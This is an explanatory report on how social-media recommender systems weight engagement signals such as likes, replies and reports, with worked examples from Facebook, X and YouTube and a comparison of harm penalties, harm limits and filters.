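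A company may not be able to fix all this by replacing a few badly chosen actions. Ten months after announcing the MSI change, Zuckerberg (2018) wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that Facebook's research suggested that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more on average with content as it approaches the line, even when they don't like it.

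If that is right, stricter rules solve only part of the problem. Suppose a platform bans videos that recommend eating fewer than 800 calories a day. The worst videos disappear, but the most engaging of those left will tend to be the ones recommending 850. The algorithm will rank them higher, and creators will learn to make more of them. Zuckerberg called this an incentive problem and proposed reducing the distribution of borderline content as well as removing content that broke the rules.

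The statement rests on research that Facebook described without publishing the underlying data. It also holds only on average, since some harmless posts are extremely engaging and some borderline ones are not. Even so, for the fourth column, a reader should assume that borderline content produces every engagement action on the list, except where the company has data showing otherwise.

### Ranking two posts with Twitter's weights

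Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, including engagement weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that in the first version a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the weights changed soon after the release. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by ernests, uses a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply is worth 27 likes, close to the 30 that Facebook gave a significant comment.

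When someone replies to a tweet and its author answers, the author controls half of the exchange. In Ernests's example, a tweet has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of such an exchange. The like adds 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the score, and the exchange adds 0.01 × 75 = 0.75. If an author provokes people and then answers all of them, the model is likely to predict more exchanges.

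Unlike the MSI points, Twitter's list had large negative weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", and −369 for a report. The example below scores two posts for the same viewer, one showing photographs of a garden and the other insulting the fans of a rival football club. It uses invented probabilities and omits the formula's remaining terms.

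| Action | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: contribution | Insult: probability | Insult: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.001 | −0.074 | 0.003 | −0.222 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0001 | −0.037 | 0.0005 | −0.185 |
| Score | | | 0.194 | | 0.328 |

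The insult ranks first, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the garden. Nearly all of the insult's advantage comes from replies. If the model's estimated chance of a report were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the insult's score would fall to 0.144 and the garden would rank first. To offset that increase, the insult's chance of a like would have to rise from 6 to about 43 per cent.

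In general, the report term outweighs the like term when

chance of a report > chance of a like ÷ 738

because 369 / 0.5 = 738. This is easy to misread as "one report cancels 738 likes". JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code that X published in August 2026, corrects the same mistake about the newer weights. The formula multiplies predicted probabilities for one viewer and doesn't count reports already made. Reports are so rare that without a huge weight the term would hardly register at all. A campaign of false reports therefore doesn't subtract a fixed amount from a post, though it might still affect the training data or other safety systems.

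### What a report misses

The Knight Institute welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because users could improve their feeds by telling the algorithm what they didn't want. This helps people who want to avoid abuse or gore, but it does much less about harmful content that viewers enjoy.

A second viewer, who hates the rival club, sees the same insult. She has a 25 per cent chance of liking it, an 8 per cent chance of retweeting it and a 2 per cent chance of replying. Her chance of giving negative feedback is 1 in 2,000, and her chance of reporting it is 1 in 100,000. With the 2023 weights, the post scores 0.43, higher than it did for the first viewer, and the report term subtracts less than 0.004. Multiplying the weight on reports by ten would lower the score by about 0.03.

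A negative weight on predicted reports therefore keeps a post away from people who would object to it but still lets it reach others. The people who wouldn't object may be the ones it harms most, such as a user with an eating disorder who watches crash-diet videos to the end. When a post targets other people, such as a minority the viewer dislikes, the viewer has even less reason to report it, and those people may never see it.

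The same sorting can make reports an unreliable safety metric. As the model gets better at steering posts away from people who object to them, reports fall, even if just as many people see harmful posts as before. A company would be wrong to read this drop as progress, because it comes from a change in who sees the posts, not in what they contain.

### What X disclosed in 2026, and what it kept back

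Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, X didn't, and a new version appeared only in January 2026. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found it of little use for understanding how X works. X released code again in May, and helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* goes through it in detail. That release contained the formula without the numbers, so a reader could see that reports counted against a post but not how much.

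The release of 13 August 2026 included the weights. JOPR counts about sixty predictions, but X's own notes list only fifteen, so the table is better built from the configuration file than from the documentation. A like still has a weight of 0.5. A reply has 5, copying a post's link has 20 and a report has −234. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a better balance.

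In 2023 the Knight Institute saw no sign that Twitter predicted whether a user would pause on a tweet. It approved, because people pause on trashy content that they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does count viewing time, adding 0.004 to a post's score for each predicted second. A minute adds 0.24, about as much as a 48 per cent chance of a like. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two new models, one to predict viewing time more accurately and one to find posts that people read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much influence they have. Musk announced them along with a chart of the seconds that users spend on X each day, which suggests that the company wanted the models to increase that time.

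Later changes show why ratios matter more than single weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracks the releases and finds that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a later version, which he describes as a heavier penalty. But the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86 likes to 79. The weight on a report stayed at −234, so its penalty fell from 468 likes to about 330. The penalty for "not interested" did increase relative to the weight on copying a link, which stayed at 20. Both JOPR and Mick read the code with the help of AI models, and neither account is official.

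The reply term caused problems for X, as it had for Facebook. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes research on 715 American users, who completed a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Replies made up less than 7 per cent of interactions, but Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, pointed out that the algorithm weights them far more heavily than likes. Nikita Bier, whom Engadget calls X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor contributed most to such posts.

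Bier said that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that this had greatly reduced the problem. In JOPR's reading, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other and the post is original, so a reply to a friend's post earns 20 points, four times as many as a reply to a stranger's provocation. The change is sensible, since a conversation between friends is closer to what a reply was supposed to represent. The evidence that it worked is Bier's own statement, and Engadget's reporter said that his feed suggested otherwise.

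X also labels posts that fish for replies, and according to its documentation, the label removes their reply points. Mick couldn't confirm that the removal was in force, because one of the switches isn't in the public code.

Other omissions matter more for safety. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers couldn't study how to get past them. An anonymous list, *What's missing (2026)*, adds the trained parameters of Phoenix, the model that makes the predictions, and several severity cutoffs that X had overwritten with a dummy value. Outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix system before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).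 That shows that the code works, but not what probabilities X's own trained model assigns to a given post.

An outsider can fill in the first two columns of the table with some confidence but has to guess at the fourth. Under the weights, a 1 per cent predicted chance of a report lowers a post's score by 2.34 points, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the model ever predicts 1 per cent for a post that incites violence. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes a related point about bias. Earlier code contained visible references to Musk's posts and to Republican and Democratic ones, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model, where nobody can find it by reading the code.

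### The harms with no row

The last step is to go through the list of harms. The entries below cover only the scoring formulas.

| Harm | Facebook's MSI points, 2018 | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post upsets the viewer | No penalty; an angry face adds points | Penalties for negative feedback and reports | Penalties for "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports |
| Post harms a viewer who enjoys it | No term | No term | No term |
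| Viewer loses sleep | No term | No term | No penalty; each second adds to the score |
| Stranger makes unwanted contact | Messages add points, fewer between strangers | Replies add points | Replies add points |
| Post endangers people who don't use the app | No term | No term | No term |

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company ignores a harm, because other parts of the system may deal with it. X, for example, has separate visibility rules that can hide a post or put a warning in front of it. JOPR found that 26 of the checks apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author. The reasoning is that a classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible also catches legitimate posts, and that hiding a post the user asked for is a worse mistake than hiding a stranger's.

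This is sensible for spam, but when a user with an eating disorder follows a dozen crash-diet accounts, it means the posts most likely to harm her go through the fewest checks. Whether the remaining checks would stop them depends partly on classifiers that X hasn't published.

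## Writing safety into the objective: penalties, limits and filters

To build safety into a recommender system, a company needs an estimate of how much harm each post is likely to do and a rule for how that estimate affects the ranking. There are three main types of rule. A penalty lowers the score of a harmful post, a limit caps the harm that the feed as a whole may do, and a filter removes dangerous posts before ranking.

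### Estimating harm post by post

From here on, E is a post's predicted engagement score and H is its expected harm, which is the probability that showing the post hurts someone multiplied by the severity of that harm. If all the harms are about equally serious, H can be treated as that probability.

People can label only a tiny fraction of posts, so companies train classifiers to imitate human labels. YouTube has outside evaluators rate videos against public guidelines. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) reports that each of these videos gets up to nine opinions, and that doctors advise on videos about medical treatments. YouTube then uses models to apply the evaluators' standards to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

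Surveys provide another kind of label. In an overview of its recommendation system, YouTube says it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict how everyone else would rate them. It holds back some of the answers to check the predictions. These ratings can identify videos that people regret watching, but not harm that viewers don't notice or don't mind. For example, YouTube says someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

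A classifier can seem accurate and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 100 posts in 100,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which is 999 posts. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged posts, about 8 per cent, are harmful. H for a flagged post should be about 0.08, and a company that sets H to 1 overstates the danger about twelvefold. Engineers call a classifier calibrated when its scores match the observed frequency of harm.

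At the top of the feed, the classifier more often underestimates harm than overestimates it. Suppose a thousand equally engaging posts all have a true H of 0.30, and the classifier scores them between 0.10 and 0.50. Any rule that favours low H will put the posts scored 0.10 first, and these are the ones whose harm the classifier underestimated most. The classifier will therefore be more accurate on a random sample of posts than on the posts people see, so a company should also have people label samples of what the feed showed.

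### Putting a price on harm

The simplest design subtracts a penalty from each post's score:

score = E − λH

The penalty weight, λ, is the amount of engagement the company will give up to avoid one unit of expected harm. X's negative weight on predicted reports works this way, with reports as a proxy for harm. The table applies the formula to three invented posts: A (E = 10, H = 0.30), B (E = 9, H = 0.05) and C (E = 6, H = 0.01).

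| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 9.10 | 8.85 | 5.97 | A |
| 10 | 7 | 8.50 | 5.90 | B |
| 100 | −20 | 4 | 5 | C |

B overtakes A at λ = 4, because choosing B gives up 1 point of engagement and avoids 0.25 units of harm, and 1 / 0.25 = 4. C overtakes B only at λ = 75, because it loses 3 more points and avoids only another 0.04 units. Any λ between 4 and 75 ranks B first, so in this case the company doesn't need a precise value, but it does need to know roughly where such crossing points lie. It can find them only by calculating them for real posts.

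λ is also meaningful only relative to the units of E and H. If engineers retrain the engagement model and all its scores double, the same λ has half its former effect. Something similar happened at X when the weight on a like rose and the weight on a report stayed the same.

A stronger penalty requires a more accurate classifier. An error of 0.1 in H moves a post's score by 1 point at λ = 10, but by 7.5 points at λ = 75, which is more than the difference in engagement between A and C. If λ is very high and the classifier is poor, the feed ranks posts largely by the classifier's mistakes.

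### Setting a ceiling

Instead of choosing a price, a company can choose the amount of harm it will accept and get as much engagement as possible within that limit:

maximise E subject to H ≤ c

Here E and H are averages over everything the feed shows, and c is the harm limit. The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn it back into a penalty, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = E − λ(H − c)

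For any fixed λ, the feed that maximises L is also the one that maximises E − λH, because λc is a constant. The difference is that nobody has to guess λ. The system starts with some value, measures the harm that results, and adjusts:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − c))

λ goes up when harm is above the limit and down when harm is below it. The max keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward harm. The step size, η, sets how fast λ changes.

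Suppose the limit is 0.10, η is 15 and λ starts at zero. For simplicity, the feed shows one post at a time, and the table leaves out C, which never comes close to first place.

| Step | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Post shown | H | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | A | 0.30 | 0 + 15 × 0.20 = 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.10 | 8.85 | A | 0.30 | 3 + 15 × 0.20 = 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.20 | 8.70 | B | 0.05 | 6 − 15 × 0.05 = 5.25 |

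After the third step, λ falls by 0.75 each time the feed shows B. Once λ drops below 4, the feed shows A for one step and λ rises by 3 again. The feed settles into showing A one time in five, so average harm is exactly 0.10 and average engagement is 9.2. Safe RLHF, a method of training chat assistants, uses the same kind of update.

This limit applies to the average, so one in five views still carries a harm of 0.30. If the company meant that no single post should exceed 0.10, it has to apply the limit to each post. A would then never appear, and engagement would be 9.

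With a step size as large as 15, λ keeps moving between 3.75 and 6.75. With a much smaller step size, it would stay close to 4, the point at which A and B change places. That value is the rate at which engagement falls as the limit is tightened. Tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.09 would therefore reduce engagement by about 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points, which managers can weigh against the harm avoided.

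### When a price can't do the work of a ceiling

Limits and penalties are not always interchangeable, even though the Lagrangian turns a limit into a penalty. Suppose a company is choosing between three complete ranking policies.

| Policy | E | H |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 7.5 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 6 | 0.05 |

All three policies are on the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which performance can't rise without more harm. But no value of λ makes the middle policy the best of the three. It beats the loose policy only if λ is above 25, since it gives up 2.5 points to avoid 0.10 units of harm, and it beats the strict policy only if λ is below 10. As λ rises past 16, the best policy changes directly from the loose one to the strict one.

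A harm limit of 0.20 does select the middle policy if the company has to pick one of the three. If it can mix them, it does better by using the loose policy 60 per cent of the time and the strict one 40 per cent. Harm is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, and engagement is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, compared with 7.5 for the middle policy.

Whether mixing is acceptable depends on who gets which policy. If each user alternates between the two, everyone bears the same average risk. If 60 per cent of users always get the loose policy, they bear six times the expected harm of the others, a difference that doesn't show in the average. A company or a regulator might well forbid that, and then the middle policy can be found only by setting a limit. If a team tries several values of λ and sees harm jump from 0.30 to 0.05, there may still be a policy in between.

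### Harm that builds up over an evening

Both designs have so far treated each post separately, although a run of crash-diet videos can do more damage than its parts. A constrained Markov decision process extends the limit to effects over time. It has five parts: a state x, which for a feed describes the user and what she has recently seen; an action a, such as showing her a particular video; a probability of moving to each possible next state; a reward r, such as engagement; and a cost h, the harm at that step. The problem is to find the policy that maximises

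expected Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ) subject to expected Σ γᵗ h(xₜ, aₜ) ≤ d

The sums run over time steps t, d is the limit on total harm, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later effects count for less.

Suppose a diet video would bring 3 points of engagement and 0.01 units of harm, and a cooking video would bring 2 points and no harm. With a penalty weight of 20, the diet video scores 2.8 and the cooking video scores 2. But suppose a user who watches the diet video then wants more like it, so that the next four videos together bring 10 points and 0.20 units of harm. After the cooking video, the next four together bring 8 points and no harm. Over the whole evening, with γ = 1, starting with the diet video scores 13 − 20 × 0.21 = 8.8, and starting with the cooking video scores 10. A limit of 0.10 on the evening's harm would rule out the diet video sequence.

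De Pasquale and colleagues discuss this choice for fairness rather than harm. They prefer a soft constraint, which the system has to satisfy over time, to a hard one, which it has to satisfy at every step. Their reasons are that feedback can bring back a disparity that a one-off correction removed, and that strict rules at each step may greatly reduce engagement. The argument also applies to harms that can even out, such as too many sensational posts on one day and fewer on the next. It doesn't apply to harms that can't be undone, such as a suicide, because a safer period doesn't make up for them.

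The transition probabilities are the difficult part, because a company would have to know how watching one video changes what a person wants and how she feels, and engagement logs contain only part of that. De Pasquale and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning, a common trial-and-error method for such problems, as still largely experimental in recommender systems. A cruder substitute is to add a running count to the state by hand, for example to limit each user to two borderline diet videos a day.

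### Removing items before ranking

A filter drops every post whose H exceeds a threshold and ranks the rest by engagement. With a threshold of 0.20, the filter removes A, and B ranks first. This is the easiest design to build and explain, and no amount of engagement can bring back a post that the classifier scores above the threshold.

However, a filter has no effect on the ranking of posts below the threshold. If the stock also contains a post D with E = 9.5 and H = 0.19, D ranks first, although B is nearly as engaging and much safer. With a penalty weight of 10, B would beat D by 8.5 to 7.6. Zuckerberg described this situation at Facebook, where engagement rose as content approached whatever line the company drew. A filter can move that line, but changing the order of the remaining posts requires a penalty.

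### Choosing among the three

Rare but severe harm is the best reason to use a filter. Suppose a video has one chance in 100,000 of contributing to a suicide attempt, and the company counts that as 10,000 times as bad as an upsetting evening. H is then 0.1. With λ = 4, the penalty is 0.4, so the video needs to be only slightly more engaging than its rivals to stay on top. Among millions of harmless views, it barely raises average harm, so a limit on that average does little to keep it out. A filter excludes it if the classifier recognises it.

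Filters handle false alarms badly. With the classifier described above, a filter that removes every flagged post blocks 999 harmless posts to stop 90 harmful ones. That trade-off may be acceptable where a life is at stake, but hardly for clickbait. A penalty based on the calibrated probability of harm, 0.08, lowers each flagged post's score by only 0.8 points at λ = 10, so a post that many people value can still reach them.

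A less visible weakness of a limit is that the system can enforce it only on measured harm. If the classifier detects half of all harm, the company will report 0.10 when the actual level is 0.20. The automatic update makes this worse by lowering λ when measured harm falls, even if it fell only because the company cut back on labelling. The feed then shows more harmful posts while every report shows the limit being met. The people who measure harm therefore need protection from the teams whose metrics λ holds down.

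Each design can also be gamed. Creators can find a filter's threshold by trial and error and stay just below it. A penalty has no threshold, but a post with enough engagement can still rank highly despite it. Facebook's posts with scores in the millions would have done so under almost any fixed deduction. A limit can be gamed by the company itself. If harm is measured as a percentage of all views, the company can meet the limit by increasing total views without reducing the number of harmful ones.

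Each method requires someone to choose a number. Few people could say whether the penalty weight λ should be 10 or 40, and in practice an engineer may set it in a configuration file. A filter threshold such as "risk above 0.66" is hardly clearer to anyone who doesn't know the classifier. But a board, a regulator or a parent can debate a limit such as "no more than 5 harmful views in 1,000". It therefore makes sense for senior people to set the limit in public and for engineers to find the λ that achieves it, with a filter for the few kinds of harm that nobody should accept in exchange for more engagement.

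### Penalties that depend on the user

None of the published formulas discussed earlier has a term for a post that harms a viewer who enjoys it. Two proposals from 2026 try to supply one by letting the penalty vary from user to user. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, present RankAid, which re-ranks recommendations for people who may be suicidal:

score = max(0, relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × rescue)

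The user's vulnerability, v, runs from 0 to 1. Risk measures how harmful an item could be, and rescue measures how much it could calm or comfort someone. The weights α and β set the strength of the risk and rescue adjustments. When v is 0, both adjustments disappear and the user gets the ordinary ranking.

The researchers used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings. They told a language model to act as a clinical psychologist and score each film from its title, genres and plot summary. It gave the thriller *Copycat* a risk of 0.70 and a rescue value of 0.30, and *Toy Story* 0.05 and 0.85. If the ordinary ranker gives *Copycat* a relevance of 0.60 and *Toy Story* 0.40, *Copycat* ranks higher. With α and β at 0.2, as in the main experiment, and v at 1, *Copycat* scores 0.60 − 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.52 and *Toy Story* scores 0.40 − 0.01 + 0.17 = 0.56, so *Toy Story* moves ahead.

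In the simulation, harmful films made up 9.2 per cent of the ordinary ranker's top ten. RankAid reduced that to zero at a vulnerability of 0.56 and above. Accuracy, on a standard measure that gives more credit for placing well-liked films near the top, fell from 0.220 to 0.162 at that point. It fell to 0.150 at maximum vulnerability, with no further reduction in harmful films. The total drop in accuracy is 32 per cent, though Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call it slight and acceptable.

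The study compared RankAid only with the unmodified ranker. Filtering out the films that the language model had labelled harmful would, by definition, also have cut these to zero, and would have replaced less than one film in ten. Much of RankAid's loss of accuracy probably comes from the rescue term, which raised comforting films from 53 to 97 per cent of the list. That might help someone in a crisis, but a simulation with film ratings can't show it. The method also assumes that another system already supplies a measure of each user's vulnerability. On a real platform, that would mean inferring a suicidal crisis from people's behaviour, which would miss some people in crisis, wrongly flag others, and put users' privacy at risk.

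Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, avoid this problem by having users state what they want to avoid. Their system recommends films and games in conversation, and a user might mention that she is squeamish or can't bear to see animals die. To measure risk, they combined parents' guides, which rate films from "none" to "severe" on five dimensions, with a database of specific warnings compiled by volunteers. For a squeamish user, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes 0.3. A film with moderate ratings on both gets

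(1 × 2 + 0.3 × 2) / (3 × 1.3) = 0.67

which is just above the threshold of 0.66, so it counts as unsafe. If its frightening scenes were only mild, it would get 0.59 and pass. The volunteers' warnings override the average: one matching tag, such as "excessive gore", raises the risk to 1. This keeps a single severe item from disappearing among harmless ratings, which is how rare, severe harms escape an ordinary weighted sum.

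SafeCRS combines a filter with a penalty. Hao and colleagues first collected recommendations from an existing model, removed films above the threshold and trained smaller language models to reproduce the filtered lists. They then trained these models further, rewarding them for recommending films that people on Reddit had suggested and penalising them for recommending unsafe ones. The penalty is largest for the first film on the list and falls to 29 per cent of that size for the tenth, because people are more likely to act on what they see first.

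In the offline film test, 35 per cent of the top five recommendations from GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the systems compared, broke the user's constraint. The figure for SafeCRS, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, was 1.2 per cent, but its top ten included only 11.1 per cent of the films that Reddit users had suggested, compared with 13.8 per cent for GPT-5.2. The filtering stage cut the 8-billion-parameter model's violations from 21.8 to 2.2 per cent, and the penalty then reduced them to 1.2 per cent.

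As Hao and colleagues note, none of the rival systems had any safety mechanism. A fairer test would delete the unsafe films from GPT-5.2's list using the same database and compare what was left. Some low violation rates in the games test were also very weak evidence of safety, because a system that recommends hardly any games from the catalogue has few chances to recommend an unsafe one.

Human checks gave mixed support for the labels. In a sample of 50 test cases, the films that the benchmark counted as correct met the user's constraint only 74 per cent of the time. When people judged the recommendations of two SafeCRS models, they found violations in about 0.4 per cent, which is still very low but roughly seven times the database's figure for one model and twice its figure for the other.

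The researchers also tried different settings. When they loosened the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, violations rose from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent, and the share of suggested films found rose from 10.8 to 11.3 per cent. They used the same threshold for training and for counting violations, so the strict setting did better even though it counted more films as unsafe. Raising the safety weight fourfold roughly halved violations and lowered the share of suggested films found by about 2 per cent in relative terms. (One appendix gives the default safety weight as 1 and another as 0.1, which shows how easily such a number gets lost.)

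Hao and colleagues also treated any film with incomplete safety data as unsafe. If they had counted such films as safe, the model could have avoided the penalty by recommending obscure ones. Social media companies face the same choice with every new upload and every post in a language their classifiers handle badly, and treating all of those posts as unsafe would silence a great many people.

### Penalties that fade too soon

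The automatic update has another weakness when harm takes time to appear. λ falls while no harm is appearing. If the feed then returns to a post that did damage months ago, the penalty may be too weak to stop the post from spreading again. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, calls this replay and proposes a method, RAPO, that gives the platform a lasting memory of harm.

For each region of a network, such as a community or a topic, RAPO keeps a trace that rises when harm arrives and then fades, and a "scar" that grows whenever the trace passes a threshold and, in the basic version, never shrinks. The platform multiplies the chance of each move into a region by a factor that gets smaller as the trace and scar grow, which makes it harder for content to spread into scarred regions. Suppose a post is equally likely to spread into an unharmed region and a harmed one with a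 scar of 0.5. Leaving the trace aside, the harmed region's factor is e^(−2 × 0.5) = 0.37 at the paper's setting, so its share of the spread drops from 50 to 27 per cent.

Hiremath tested this on simulated networks of 50 to 1,000 nodes by releasing an item, recording harm 50 steps late, withdrawing the item for 200 steps and then releasing it again from the same starting position. On networks of 250 nodes, with an ordinary system that learned from delayed penalties, the item's second peak was about as high as its first (a ratio of 1.01). With RAPO the ratio was 0.33, and the system earned 82 per cent of the reward of a system with no safety measure. With a rival method that blocks actions likely to reach too many sensitive nodes, the ratio was 0.78 for the same reward as RAPO. When Hiremath switched off RAPO's effect on spreading for the second release only, the ratio rose to 0.91, which is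 good evidence that this effect was responsible for the lower second peak.

The ordinary systems did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. Hiremath froze what each had learned and wiped its working memory before the second release, and he proves that under those conditions an unchanged network must respond as it did before. A real platform doesn't have to wipe its memory, and one that permanently demotes a video already has a kind of scar. The paper is also an unfinished preprint, with a placeholder in its reference list.

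Lasting penalties also prolong mistakes. If the platform blames the wrong community for some harm, the scar will keep suppressing that community's posts after the evidence has changed. Hiremath warns that this could entrench discrimination or be used for censorship. A version in which scars slowly heal did nearly as well, with a ratio of 0.38, and the small loss in performance seems worth accepting because the platform can then recover from an error.

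RankAid and SafeCRS have been tested only offline (RankAid with simulated crises), and RAPO only in simulation. None of the three has been tested on people using a live feed, who might leave, look for the missing content elsewhere or change what they post.

### What YouTube did

YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time was a full-scale test of such measures, though it wasn't mainly about safety. Its suggestions had favoured videos that attracted clicks, including many with misleading or sexual thumbnails. YouTube announced that it would now favour videos that kept people watching, counting the videos they watched afterwards as well as the one they clicked on. It later extended the change to search. Views fell by 20 per cent at once, according to YouTube's later account, and time spent watching rose.

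The new metric, watch time, helped against deceptive thumbnails because people who feel tricked soon stop watching. It didn't protect against videos that are both harmful and absorbing. Critics inside and outside the company told Fortune (2019) that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff as well as how to build the recommender, so the metric had wide influence. At the time, YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but hadn't settled how it would work. It later described "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate at four or five stars. This measure takes regret into account, but it still counts a flat-Earth video as a success when a viewer who believes it gives it a high rating.

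YouTube has used versions of all three designs for harms that satisfaction doesn't capture. Since 2011 it has filtered racy and violent videos out of recommendations, and it later began filtering out videos likely to show children in risky situations. In 2015 it began demoting sensational tabloid material. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would also recommend borderline content and harmful misinformation less often, including videos promoting fake cures for serious illnesses. The change was to affect less than 1 per cent of videos, starting in the United States. The videos stayed on the site, where subscribers and people who searched for them could still find them.

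YouTube says it doesn't remove this material because misinformation changes quickly and people often disagree about what counts as misinformation, more than they do about terrorism or child safety. A penalty makes sense here because wrongly demoting a video does less damage than wrongly removing it.

By December 2019, YouTube had made more than 30 changes. It reported that Americans spent 70 per cent less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, when the changes began. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every country where it operates. It also set a goal, similar to a harm limit but not binding, of keeping views of recommended borderline videos below 0.5 per cent of all views on the site. That would allow up to five million such views in every billion. YouTube says that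 consumption may go up and down as changes take effect.

The 70 per cent figure relies on YouTube's own classification of borderline videos, so it excludes any that the classifiers missed, both before and after the change. It also covers only one country and one way of reaching a video. The company compared two periods without a control group on the old system, so some of the fall may reflect changes in the news.

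The demotion may have done little harm to YouTube's performance. The company says that when it demoted tabloid material, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. It also says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, which seems to contradict what Zuckerberg wrote about Facebook. It gives the example of flat-Earth videos, which get fewer views than other videos, but an average over thousands of obscure uploads is weak evidence about the few that a recommender would rank highest. Field experiments are a better guide to how much such changes harm performance.

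*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), a study by outside researchers, confirmed part of the company's account. It found that YouTube had significantly reduced its recommendations of conspiracy videos, but that the number rose again after its lowest point and remained fairly high. The study suggests three reasons for the rise: creators had learned to evade the system, YouTube was replacing manual moderation with automation, or it had relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Outsiders couldn't tell which was right, and each calls for a different remedy.

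The same study found that the demotion was selective. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20 per cent of recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 fell to less than 0.5 per cent. Five others rose from less than 0.5 per cent to 25 per cent. Most of these five mixed conspiracy theories with legitimate videos, and the researchers suspected that YouTube had exempted them from demotion. If so, a higher penalty weight would not have fixed the problem, because the weakness was in a list of trusted channels.

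Demotion on one site can also change what people do on others. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found some evidence that people shared the demoted videos less on other platforms. But sharing of videos from a broader set of conspiracy-minded channels increased significantly on Reddit. The study suggests that the demotion may have pushed people towards less blatant versions of the same material. YouTube's figure for viewing that starts from its own recommendations would not capture this effect.

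*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) compared YouTube's recommendations with those from another team's audit in mid-2019. Misinformation in recommendations had changed on several topics but was not significantly different overall. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) reports a repeat of the same 2019 audit, in which recommendations on 9/11 conspiracies had become worse. The demotion had already been running for months by mid-2019, so these findings don't contradict the 70 per cent drop. They suggest that the improvement didn't continue on every topic, even though YouTube had extended the demotion and expected its classifiers to get better.

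## What safety costs in engagement and retention

When a penalty or filter pushes down posts that people would have engaged with, the company loses some engagement, at least at first. The loss depends on which posts drop and what replaces them, so the company can't work it out from the formula alone and has to compare several settings on real users.

### Estimating the price of a safety term

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to five groups and gives each group a different penalty weight, λ. After a month it compares how long each group spent in the app, and reviewers label a random sample of the posts each group saw. The numbers below are invented.

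| λ | Minutes per user per day | Harmful views per 10,000 | Minutes given up to avoid one more harmful view per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.00 | 50 | |
| 5 | 39.88 | 38 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 39.58 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 39.10 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 38.50 | 15 | 0.12 |

Plotting minutes against harmful views gives five points on an estimated Pareto frontier, and the last column is the slope between each point and the one before it. Raising λ from 0 to 5 reduces time spent by about seven seconds a day and removes a quarter of the harmful views. Raising it from 20 to 40 reduces time spent by 36 seconds and removes only five of the remaining 20 harmful views. Managers willing to give up at most 0.05 minutes for each harmful view avoided should stop at λ = 10.

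The company should drop any setting that does worse than another on both safety and engagement. If some setting does better than the current system on both, the current system isn't on the frontier, and the company can improve safety without losing engagement.

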